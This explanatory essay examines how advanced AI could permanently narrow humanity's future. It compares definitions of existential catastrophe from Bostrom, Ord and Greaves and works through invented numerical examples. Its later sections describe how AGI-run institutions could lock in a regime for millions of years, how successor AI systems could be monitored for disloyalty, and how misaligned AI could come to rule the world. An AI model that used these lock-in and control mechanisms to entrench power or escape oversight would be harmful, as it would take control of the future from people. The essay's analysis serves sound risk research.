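# Could Advanced AI Permanently Narrow Humanity's Future? The Argument from Lost Options

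## What does it mean to say that AI could narrow humanity's future?

In the study of long-term risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), an existential catastrophe is either the extinction of humanity or some other permanent loss of most of what its future could have been worth. In the second case, people go on living, perhaps for thousands of years, under an arrangement that no one can ever change.

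In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), the Oxford researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord use an invented case to explain why the second outcome belongs with the first. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to stop any rebellion, and nobody can escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that agriculture fails for decades and the last humans die. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, then the catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that most of the damage came much earlier, because once the regime was secure, something was bound to wipe humanity out eventually. They want a definition under which the catastrophe happened when humanity entered the regime.

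A permanent arrangement might also be harmful without looking like a disaster. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes a passage in which Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the choice may make the rest of its life worse. Similarly, Ord would count an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress as an existential catastrophe if humanity could have gone far beyond its present state.

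### How Bostrom and Ord define it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). He first defined it as a risk where a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such outcomes into four groups, only one of which consists of sudden extinctions. Another group, "shrieks", covers futures in which humanity's successors gain powers far beyond ours but realise only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable".

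Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, changed the wording to define an existential risk as one that could bring the intelligent life that began on Earth to a "premature" end, or do lasting and drastic damage to its "potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes the end that physics will eventually impose, so Bostrom counts a civilisation as a success if it dies with the universe after achieving a good part of what it could. "Desirable" brings in a value judgment that is not needed to establish whether humanity has died out, because whether a surviving civilisation has made poor use of its chances depends on what is worth having.

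The 2013 paper also has a new set of four classes:

- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the highest level of technology it could have reached;
- flawed realization, in which it reaches that level but gets only a small part of the possible value out of it, and cannot put this right;
- subsequent ruination, in which it arrives in good shape and loses its prospects later.

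The shortest definition comes from Ord (2020), who describes existential risks in *The Precipice* as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He does not mention extinction separately. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that he had no need to, since a humanity that has died out has lost its potential, and she treats his definition and Bostrom's of 2013 as essentially equivalent. Ord sorts the catastrophes by which outcome becomes fixed: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world with civilisation intact but "locked into a terrible form". He includes cases where a remote chance of recovery remains, and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague.

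These definitions exclude many terrible outcomes. Bostrom gives the example of a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade, which would be horrific but which humanity as a whole could recover from. Ord likewise excludes new dark ages, however terrible.

The other is that both writers use "humanity" to include any intelligent successors humans may have, not just the biological species. A world in which machines have replaced people is therefore not automatically a catastrophe. Bostrom worries that the machines in such a world might lack consciousness, in which case the future could be rich and capable but have nobody in it to enjoy it.

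### The argument in four claims

Applied to AI, the concern about a narrowing future comes down to four claims:

1. Many different long-run outcomes are still reachable.
2. Advanced AI could remove many of them.
3. The removal could be permanent.
4. That would be a grave loss.

A reachable outcome is a long-run future that could still come about. It is not obvious that there are many of them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) sets out several views on which there are few. On one view, humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years. On another, Darwinian competition will push intelligent life towards maximal reproduction wherever it spreads. On a third, moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to one goal, such as the happiness of all creatures. If any of these views is right, the long-run future can hardly vary, and there are few alternatives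 for AI to rule out.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue instead that society could stabilise for millions or even trillions of years in many different forms, and that early events would decide which. Path-dependence means that a later state depends on earlier events that could have gone differently, and this is a strong form of it. They hold this view with some caution, allowing that someone could reasonably argue that any one of the rival outcomes is the probable one, and that most people might come to similar ideas about what is good if they thought for long enough.

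The second claim is about AI, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can. AI could narrow humanity's future by causing extinction. In an example Bostrom gave in 2002, a superintelligent machine is given the badly chosen goal of solving a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. AI could also narrow the future while leaving people alive. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, partly because software, unlike a human official, need not age or die.

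They say that this claim is about feasibility and that they discuss likelihood only briefly. The "could" in the second and third claims above likewise means only that something is possible. Someone might accept all four claims and still think the bad outcome improbable.

Lock-in would make the removal permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define an important feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before, and only a much smaller set of possibilities has a non-trivial probability afterwards. Extinction is one of their examples. Another, which involves no deaths, is many independent groups setting out to colonise space in different directions, after which nobody can ever again coordinate the whole of civilisation. Path-dependence is a weaker idea than lock-in. A country's legal system may be shaped heavily by accidents of its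 history and still be open to reform, whereas a locked-in feature has little prospect of changing.

The fourth claim is about value, and Bostrom supports it partly with arithmetic. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of normal length. This is his most conservative figure, which leaves out space travel and digital minds. He also quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the war that kills everyone ends human history.

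This reasoning assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that it doesn't matter when the lives occur or whether the people exist yet. Many philosophers reject at least one of these assumptions. Greaves notes that people who don't think early extinction is enormously bad are still likely to see a permanent, technologically enforced tyranny as a catastrophe. So someone may care a great deal about the second outcome described at the start of this section and much less about the first.

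Bostrom also gives an argument that does not depend on counting lives. People today may be badly wrong about what is worth wanting. If so, he argues, preserving and improving humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it has great option value. Option value is the value of being able to choose later instead of committing now.

Neither argument shows that losing outcomes is bad in itself. Kritika Maheshwari, reviewing Ord's book in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, points out that the futures still open to humanity include genocides, wars and long ages of mass suffering. If extinction were bad because it closed off all open futures, it would be bad partly because it closed off those. She suggests counting only the good futures. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly think lock-in could be good if it fixed, say, basic human rights in place. Some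 stability may even be necessary to keep bad values from taking hold permanently. The fourth claim therefore needs a judgment about which outcomes would disappear, and the first three claims do not provide one.

### Four meanings of "narrow"

A "narrow" or "wide" future is a loose description, not the name of a theory. The literature mostly uses the more specific terms above. For example, *Better Futures*, a collection of essays from the research organisation Forethought, has sections headed "Keeping our options open" and "Persistent path-dependence is likely, soon". People who talk about narrowing can mean at least four things, and an argument that supports one of them may not support the others.

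Most literally, narrowing humanity's future means making fewer outcomes reachable. Extinction is the clearest example. Ord writes, in a passage Maheshwari quotes, that extinction would "eliminate all possibilities but one". This may be too strong if taken strictly because, as Greaves objects, perhaps no future ever becomes completely impossible.

In a second sense, the future narrows when probability becomes concentrated on a few outcomes, even if the others remain possible. Suppose that a hundred futures each have a 1% chance, and that some event raises one of them to 95% and leaves the other ninety-nine to share the remaining 5%. All hundred are still possible, but the future seems less open than before. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a similar case, a variant of their totalitarian regime from which humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Lock-in, as defined above, is also a matter of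 probability and does not require any outcome to become impossible.

"Narrow" can also refer to the number of people who decide. In one of Bostrom's scenarios from 2002, a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals. If the machine becomes powerful enough to take over the world, the future may reflect only the peculiar values of its owners or designers. Having fewer people decide often comes with a smaller range of possible outcomes, but it need not. A group of ten could keep many possibilities open or hand the decision back to everyone else. Options can also be lost when everyone takes part, since eight billion people could vote, freely and by a large majority, for something irreversible.

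Finally, "narrow" may mean that good outcomes are a small share of all the possible ones. This could be true even if AI never removed any of them. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might pick a future that looked like the best of all but turned out to be dismally flawed. For instance, it might hold vast numbers of very happy minds but lack some other ingredient that a really good future needs. If good futures are rare, having more outcomes to choose from is of little use to people who cannot tell which ones are good.

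## What exactly would be lost: options, potential or expected value?

Anyone who says that an event has narrowed humanity's future has to specify whether it reduced the number of options, the value of the best future still possible, or expected value (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities). The choice matters a great deal for events that leave some hope of a good future and for events that remove only bad outcomes. It hardly matters if extinction is certain, because that reduces all three.

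Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity's long-run future has five possible outcomes. Extinction is worth 0, a permanent dictatorship is worth 10, and three other outcomes are worth 40, 70 and 100. At the start, all five are equally likely. Then one of these events happens:

- Takeover: a dictatorship seizes power. It has a 99% chance of being permanent and a 1% chance of giving way to the best outcome.
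- Treaty: an agreement makes extinction and dictatorship impossible and leaves the other three outcomes equally likely.
- Accident: the probability of extinction rises to 96%, and each of the other four outcomes keeps a 1% chance.

| Situation | Outcomes still possible | Best outcome | Entropy (bits) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 100 | 2.32 | 44 |
| After the takeover | 2 | 100 | 0.08 | 10.9 |
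| After the treaty | 3 | 100 | 1.58 | 70 |
| After the accident | 5 | 100 | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Entropy, a measure from information theory, describes how evenly probability is spread across outcomes. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely, so it fits the sense of "narrow" in which probability is concentrated on a few outcomes.

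For anyone who accepts these values, the accident is the worst of the three events, but it leaves the number of possible outcomes at 5 and the value of the best outcome at 100. Entropy falls after the accident, but it also falls after the treaty, which removed only the two worst outcomes. Measured by entropy, the takeover narrows the future more than the accident does, even though the accident leaves only a fifth as much expected value.

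### Counting the options

In a 2015 discussion of the Cotton-Barratt and Ord paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter reported a suggestion from the researcher Daniel Dewey that existential risk is a reduction in the number of options available. The commenter thought this definition was doomed because an objective count of options would probably turn into a count of something physical that nobody cares about, such as how many particles humanity has, how many arrangements they can take, or how much energy is left.

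The objection is a good one. Two futures that differ only in the position of a single atom are physically different, but no one wants to count them as two options. Counting them as one requires a judgment about which differences matter, and physics doesn't settle that.

Economists ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus of options by how much freedom they give the person choosing. They started from three axioms, all of which seem plausible:

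1. Any two menus with a single option give equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
2. A menu of two options gives more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they rank against each other.

These axioms require us to rank menus by the number of options they contain. The first axiom ranks the menus {a} and {b} equally. The third lets us add c to both, so {a, c} and {b, c} also rank equally, and repeating this step shows that all menus of the same size do. The second axiom ranks {a, b} above {a}, so by the third, {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c}. A longer menu therefore always ranks above a shorter one, whatever the options are. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle "naive".

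The economist Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom. Someone who wants to walk home from the office might be allowed only to walk, or only to hop home on one leg. Each menu has one option, but Sen thought it absurd to say that both give the same effective freedom. The axiom gives an even stranger result for the long-run future, since a world certain to flourish and a world certain to end would be equally wide because each has one outcome.

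Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had already shown that this axiom conflicts with two other natural ideas about freedom. Suppose the options are flourishing and extinction, and every reasonable person prefers flourishing. Adding flourishing to a menu that contains only extinction should increase freedom, while adding extinction to a menu that contains only flourishing should leave it unchanged, because no reasonable person would choose extinction. Both additions produce the same two-option menu, which would then give more freedom than extinction alone and the same freedom as flourishing alone, so the two single-option menus cannot give equal freedom. A measure of freedom needs some information about what people have reason to want if it is to distinguish worthwhile options from worthless ones.

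Even a better way of counting options would miss the loss caused by the accident. The best of the five outcomes is still on the list afterward, but it has only a 1% chance of happening. The economists didn't need probabilities because a person choosing from a menu can have anything on it, whereas humanity can't simply choose the best outcome.

### Flexibility and power

A person may also want more options without valuing freedom for its own sake. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and pick one item from it later. If they know what they will want, a menu is worth only as much as its best item, so merging two menus produces one no better than the better of the two. Kreps allowed the merged menu to be better than either, and showed that we can explain such choices by treating people as uncertain about their future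 tastes.

For example, a traveller is equally likely to want the sea or the mountains next month, and values the right destination at 100 and the wrong one at 0. A ticket to only one of them is worth 50 to her today, while an open ticket is worth 100 because she can choose once she knows which she wants.

This is a reasonable argument for a wide future, since later generations may want things that nobody wants now. However, Kreps assumed that a menu is always at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, which implies that humanity could never gain by ruling something out. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends his analysis to people who sometimes prefer commitment. Someone trying to stop smoking, for instance, may prefer a house with no cigarettes in it. The treaty might help for the same reason, if humanity might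 otherwise choose badly.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2021) offers a related measure from AI research. It defines an agent's power in a given situation as roughly the average value the agent could obtain from there by acting optimally, across many possible goals. The paper uses this definition to prove that in many environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep a range of options available.

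More options give an agent more power, but each one adds less than the one before. In a simple case, each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, and the agent picks whichever is worth most. With n outcomes to choose from, it can expect to get n/(n + 1), which is a half with one outcome, three quarters with three, and five sixths with five.

If humanity could pick from the five outcomes, the treaty would reduce its power from five sixths to three quarters. Power is averaged over many goals, including some that extinction or dictatorship would serve best, so ruling out those outcomes lowers it. That makes sense in a study of what agents with arbitrary goals tend to do, but less sense as an account of what humanity stands to lose. The measure also assumes optimal choice, which is a problem because much of the worry about AI is that humanity may choose badly or may not be the one choosing.

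### The best future still possible

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential, so what counts as one depends on what "potential" means. It could mean the value of the best future that humanity can still reach, which is the first reading Greaves considers in her 2024 paper on these definitions in *The Monist*. Potential in this sense can fall but never rise, because presumably a future that is impossible now can't become possible later. She gives the example of someone who decides not to go to a party, and so perhaps permanently loses the future in which they spend their life with a person they would have met there.

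Greaves has two objections. First, she doubts that any future ever becomes completely impossible. Even if humanity died out, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore it, atom for atom, so the best possible future would be the same before and after extinction. She points out that whether a possibility is "live" depends on how probable it is. So anyone who dismisses this one because it isn't live is already using probabilities and not just possibilities.

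Her other objection uses a case called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian government takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. There is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. Greaves thinks this chance is good, but not enough to stop the takeover from being an existential catastrophe. But the best future is still possible. The takeover in the table is a version of her case, and the best outcome is worth 100 both before and after it.

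This reading values the future by its best possible outcome, just as someone who knows their own tastes would value one of Kreps's menus by its best item. That makes sense for a person who can choose the best item and be sure of getting it, but humanity can't be sure of getting its best future. Greaves concludes that an event can be an existential catastrophe simply by moving a lot of probability from much better futures to much worse ones.

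The best case is still informative because expected value can never exceed it. If an event made every outcome above 10 unreachable, an expected value of 44 would fall to 10 or less, which would be a serious loss. But losing the best outcomes can lower expected value only slightly if they were already very unlikely, and expected value can fall seriously even when the best case stays the same.

### Losing expected value

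Cotton-Barratt and Ord had made much the same point in 2015, using the example of a regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. They argued that it is unclear under Bostrom's definition whether this is an existential catastrophe, and that both answers are strange. Saying no seems wrong, since people should want to avoid such a regime for the same reasons they want to avoid existential catastrophes. But if humanity later escapes and recovers, saying yes seems odd, because the loss of potential was not permanent. They proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

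On this definition, the loss occurs at the time of the takeover, when expected value falls from 44 to 10.9, and it still counts as a loss if humanity later escapes. If humanity then reaches the best outcome, expected value rises to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. They suggest that the origin of life was probably one.

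They also say that if the hope of escape later disappears, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe, because it loses most of its remaining expected value. This is only true if life under the regime is worth very little. In the table, the dictatorship is worth 10, so losing the last hope reduces expected value by 8%, from 10.9 to 10. If the dictatorship were worth 0.1, expected value would fall by 91%, from about 1.1 to 0.1, and there would be a second catastrophe. Even then, the loss would be only one point, compared with about 41 lost in the takeover itself.

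One could instead define an existential catastrophe by actual value, as an event that in fact makes the future much worse. Greaves thinks this definition is reasonable, but it can give odd results. Suppose you help a stranger across the road. The small delay affects which people are later born, and one of them sets up a permanent dictatorship a century from now. By this definition, your help was an existential catastrophe. She finds it more natural to say that a harmless event unpredictably led to a catastrophe. A definition based on expected value avoids the odd result, because your help made no foreseeable difference to humanity's prospects.

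### Greaves's inequality

Greaves gives the expected-value definition an exact form. Leaving out the labels for whose evidence is being used and when, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p<sub>C</sub>] > α (E[V, p] − E[V, p<sub>X</sub>])

The symbols have these meanings:

- V gives the value of each possible future.
- p is the set of probabilities that an evaluator's evidence supports at a given time.
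- E[V, p] is the expected value of the future under those probabilities.
- p<sub>C</sub> is p adjusted on the supposition that C happens.
- X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and p<sub>X</sub> is p adjusted on the supposition that X happens.
- α is the fraction of value that an event must destroy to count. Greaves suggests 90%, but says that 50% would also be reasonable.

The left side is the expected value that C would remove. The bracket on the right is the expected value that immediate extinction would remove, which Greaves uses to measure the value of humanity's future.

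In the example, immediate extinction would reduce expected value from 44 to 0, so the bracket equals 44. The accident removes 41.8, or 95%, so it counts as an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. The takeover removes 33.1, or 75%, so it counts if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

Even if the dictatorship were certain to last for ever, it would remove 34 out of 44, or 77%, which is below the higher threshold of 90%. A regime worth 10 is therefore not an existential catastrophe at that threshold, however secure it is.

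The result also depends on the value of outcomes unrelated to the regime. If the best outcome were worth 10,000 instead of 100, expected value would be 2,024 at the start and 109.9 after the takeover. That 95% loss would meet either threshold, even though the dictatorship would be just as bad and just as likely to last. So two people can agree on everything about a regime and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe, because one of them expects more from the alternative. Greaves accepts that α is vague and thinks it should be, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

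Comparing everything with extinction solves a problem in the earlier definition. If happy aliens, whom humanity will never meet, added 1,000 to the value of every outcome, the takeover would reduce total expected value from 1,044 to 1,010.9, a loss of only 3%. Under the earlier definition, the takeover would then count as a minor setback rather than a catastrophe. Greaves's inequality is not affected, because the aliens would also be there if humanity went extinct. Their 1,000 points cancel out, and the takeover still removes 33.1 out of 44.

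However, the comparison only works for people who think early extinction would be very bad. Suppose someone expects so much suffering that they value humanity's future at 10 points less than extinction. The bracket is then −10, and with α at 90% the right side is −9. An event that changes nothing removes 0, which is greater than −9, so under this inequality every trivial event would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves says people who do not think early extinction is enormously bad would need a different benchmark, and she leaves open what it should be.

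### Finding out is not the catastrophe

There are different ways to suppose that an event happens, and they can give different answers. Greaves illustrates this with a case called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance movement forms and people keep hoping to win, but powerful AI has already made the regime permanent, and only the regime's inner circle knows. One day, everyone else finds out. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and people only learned about it when they made the discovery.

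Conditioning, the usual way to update probabilities, gives the wrong answer here. Suppose people thought there was a 10% chance that the regime was permanent, and that the future is worth 10 if it is and 60 if it isn't. Expected value is then 55. If the discovery raises the probability of permanence to 95%, conditioning on it reduces expected value to 12.5. That is a 77% loss, so the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold.

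Greaves instead uses counterfactual imaging, which means considering what would be true if the event happened while keeping fixed whatever the event does not cause. Finding evidence that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent. So in the worlds where the regime is fragile, it stays fragile, and people have misleading evidence about it. The probability of permanence stays at 10% and expected value stays at 55, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. Philosophers use the same method in decision theory to separate actions that cause good results from actions that are only evidence of them.

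Some of the LessWrong commenters noticed this problem in 2015. If people learn that a comet will probably hit the Earth, they will expect much less of the future, but learning about the comet destroys nothing. One commenter joked that people could then keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks. Greaves answers this sort of worry by arguing that, in Secret lock-in, people plausibly couldn't make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. She therefore thinks calling the discovery a catastrophe would do little practical harm, though she would prefer not to.

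One author told the commenters that the paper specified objective probabilities for this reason. Under objective probabilities, the future got worse when the regime became permanent, whether or not anyone knew. When asked where these probabilities come from, the author suggested something like an average of what many hypothetical observers would believe, but admitted this wasn't fully worked out.

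Greaves also considers objective chances. These would have to come from a theory at a higher level than fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1 and no event has ever changed that probability. John F. Kennedy, for example, put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even, an estimate that makes sense even if physics is deterministic. But it isn't clear whether the right level is biology, psychology or social science, which is why Greaves leans towards probabilities based on evidence.

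Definitions based on expected value have a different problem, because they can miss catastrophes that people already know about. Suppose that a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and that everyone has known about it since. By 2023 the evidence already includes the dictatorship, so supposing that it happened doesn't change the expected value. It therefore fails the inequality and doesn't count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests replying that it was one in 2010, judged by the evidence people had before it happened.

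### Is potential anything more than expected value?

Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible course of action. This fits everyday usage, as when someone says that a lazy student has great potential. Greaves rejects this definition, since many existential catastrophes count as catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to act well afterwards. A dictatorship would do little harm to potential in this sense, because the best possible course would presumably be to end the dictatorship.

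This objection depends on who "humanity" is. If it includes the dictator, humanity could free itself tomorrow, because the dictator could resign. If it means only the people under his control, even their best course of action may achieve nothing, and their potential is low. A defender of this reading could therefore keep it by specifying whose actions count. That would raise a question that expected value leaves out, which is whether the people who would want a better future have the power to bring it about.

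Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is equivalent to expected value. She says that her argument is not watertight, because it rules out two other readings without proving that there are no more. Still, using the term "potential" does not avoid the hard parts of assessing expected value. As the escape hatch case shows, anyone who says that an event destroyed humanity's potential needs some idea of how probable the remaining futures are and how good they would be.

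It also means that potential can rise when the number of possible outcomes falls. The treaty removes two of the five outcomes and raises expected value from 44 to 70. Preventing extinction also narrows the future in this sense. If extinction became impossible and the other four outcomes stayed equally likely, the number of outcomes would fall from five to four and entropy from 2.32 bits to 2, but expected value would rise from 44 to 55.

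Greaves defines an existential eucatastrophe as an event that increases expected value by an amount comparable to or greater than the whole existing value of humanity's future. The treaty raises expected value from 44 to 70 points, or by 59%, which makes it a borderline case. It is still plainly good, though neither the count nor entropy can show this.

### Can a measure leave values out?

The obvious objection to expected value is that people disagree about what is valuable. One LessWrong commenter called the word "value" slippery and said that the definition depended entirely on it. The commenter argued that proving the story of Jesus was a hoax would then be an existential catastrophe for Christians. Extinction, by contrast, is a matter of fact. The author who replied said that the definition made value subjective on purpose.

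Cotton-Barratt and Ord have since suggested to Greaves, in correspondence, that a purely descriptive definition might have some advantages. It might be easier to use in scientific discussions, where people often discourage explicit value judgments. With a descriptive definition, people with different values could agree on which events are existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad those events are, whereas with an evaluative one they would agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. Greaves does not think either is clearly better. For scientific work, she would have researchers use values to choose which events to study, such as lock-in through AI, and then study them in more neutral terms.

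Greaves does see a use for adding some descriptive conditions. Suppose a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people this century, all of whom live in torment. They have no descendants, and by 2200 everything is back to normal. With enough victims, this removes as much expected value as extinction would, so the inequality counts it as an existential catastrophe. But the realistic cases that worry people make the whole future worse. The definition she finally prefers therefore requires the loss to be permanent.

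A measure with no values in it has a more basic problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as a separate outcome. Suppose an analyst splits extinction into a hundred equally likely kinds, according to what killed the last humans. The world hasn't changed, but entropy at the start is now 3.65 bits instead of 2.32. After the accident, which makes extinction almost certain, entropy is 6.70 bits, so on this measure the accident has widened the future. To avoid this result, the analyst has to make a value judgment that the differences between the hundred kinds don't matter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in requires a similar judgment, because it applies only to features that someone considers important.

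So a descriptive measure can be useful to people who disagree about values, as long as they first agree on a list of outcomes. They could then discuss how likely each outcome is and how an event would change the odds, but they could not determine from the measure whether the change was a loss.

They can try several sets of values and see whether the answer changes. The accident cuts the probability of each of the four outcomes other than extinction from 20% to 1%. If extinction is valued at 0, expected value falls by 95% whatever the other four are worth, as long as their average value is above 0. People with very different ideals can therefore agree that the accident was an existential catastrophe.

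The takeover is more open to dispute. A supporter of the regime might value it at 100, the same as the best outcome. For that person, expected value rose from 62 to 100, so the takeover was an improvement. Someone who values the regime at 10 has lost three quarters of their expected value. The two can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether anything was lost, and no method of counting outcomes will resolve that disagreement.

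## How could advanced AI make an outcome permanent?

The dictatorship in the invented takeover example had a 99% chance of lasting forever. No real government has come close to that. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their native allies overthrew it. Anyone who thinks AI could permanently close off most of humanity's futures needs to explain what AI would change.

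Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak Point in "Most Important Century": Lock-In* (2021) that his account of lock-in was hand-wavy and had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is the closest thing to that report. It claims that an institution run by AGI could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and allowed it to defend itself. The institution would pursue its goals until something outside stopped it or the goals required it to stop.

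They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but they don't assume superintelligence. They also allow that the right kind of AI might take extra time to develop after AGI arrives.

Their definition of lock-in uses the probabilities that a very well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations, but without being able to predict the weather or the exact DNA of future people. A regime can therefore be locked in before its subjects know it, as in Greaves's Secret lock-in. The authors worry most about "global value lock-in", after which everyone with power holds values from a much-reduced set and is very unlikely to adopt any others.

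### Why regimes have fallen so far

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman respond to the objection that every attempt to make an outcome permanent has failed by looking at what made past governments unstable.

Outsiders can undermine a government by invading it or by setting an example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no such outsiders. None has ever existed, but the technology to run one is recent, so the authors don't think we can infer much from its absence so far.

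Leaders also die, and their successors may want different things. Caplan thinks this was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Both could be right, because most dictators may lose power before they are old, and only a few may be secure enough to die in office. If so, immortality would greatly prolong the rule of those few but do little for dictators whose generals might still overthrow them.

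New technology can change values too. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finally, coups and revolutions bring down governments when the army joins in or stands aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to beat it.

AGI could in principle remove all of these causes, so the authors conclude that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability. That seems right, but they don't claim that their list is complete. No past regime has been free of every cause on it, so nobody has seen how long such a regime would last or what would end it.

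In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse note that religious practices and political institutions can survive for centuries, partly because people can store and copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. Values can also outlive the institutions that produced them. *Position* (2026), a paper about which values AI should have, cites historical research that traces present differences in values to events whose institutional causes vanished long ago. It describes institutions and values as a joint equilibrium, in which each helps the other persist.

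This is evidence that early events can have effects that last for centuries, even when nobody plans them. It is weaker evidence that anyone could control those effects, because later generations reinterpret what they inherit.

### Writing down a goal and keeping it

A text leaves room for reinterpretation because it holds so little information. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology, because they did not record enough of their views. The first step in the mechanism is to store a goal in a mind instead of a text. The mind could be an emulation of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AGI that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders.

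The goal could be almost anything, such as making future decisions democratically, banning weapons of mass destruction, honouring a particular religion, or doing whatever some group of people would have wanted. This step assumes that people can build a mind whose judgments about new situations are mostly unambiguous.

The next step is to keep the stored mind intact. Computers already protect data with error correction, the simplest form of which is to keep several copies of each bit and go by the majority. Suppose, for illustration, that each stored bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. If a computer keeps five copies of every bit and resets them to the majority value once a day, it loses a bit only when at least three of the five copies flip on the same day. For a petabyte of data (8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits), the chance of losing even one bit in a billion years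 is about 0.01%. With three copies, the computer would lose about two million bits over the same time.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. This is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for a meteor that hits the whole computer, so the institution would also keep copies in distant places and replace any it lost. People or machines would also have to keep supplying electricity and new hardware. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this part of their argument solid, and it is hard to fault.

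### Checking that successors still share the goal

Preserving a goal is easier than getting anyone to act on it. The institution needs AI systems aligned with its goal, meaning they competently try to achieve it and never deliberately work against it. No one currently knows how to guarantee this.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that people who wanted lock-in would face a relatively easy version of the alignment problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough for them. A dominant institution could ban competing systems, so its own could be slow and expensive to check. The founders might also tolerate small differences between their values and the AI's if the alternative were an imperfect handover to every new generation of humans. If alignment turned out to be impossible, they think the likely result would be misaligned AI ruling the world, which would not keep humanity's options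 open either.

An aligned system might still change over time. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to a book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) points out that software is already immortal, yet its values often change and it "consistently rots". He also sees many good reasons to doubt that an AGI would have, as some people imagine, a separate module for its values that stayed the same while everything else changed.

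Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman share some of that doubt. Humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if AGI works the same way, learning something new could occasionally change what it wants. So they describe ways for an institution to stay on course even if individual systems drift:

- It could restart the original AI whenever an important question came up, and give it only the facts it needed to judge the case.
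- It could give many copies the same evidence in different orders, have them discuss it, and treat persistent disagreement as a warning.
- It could return working systems to a tested state often, and have less-exposed copies supervise those that needed long experience.
- It could test systems in simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) compares the first of these to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court.

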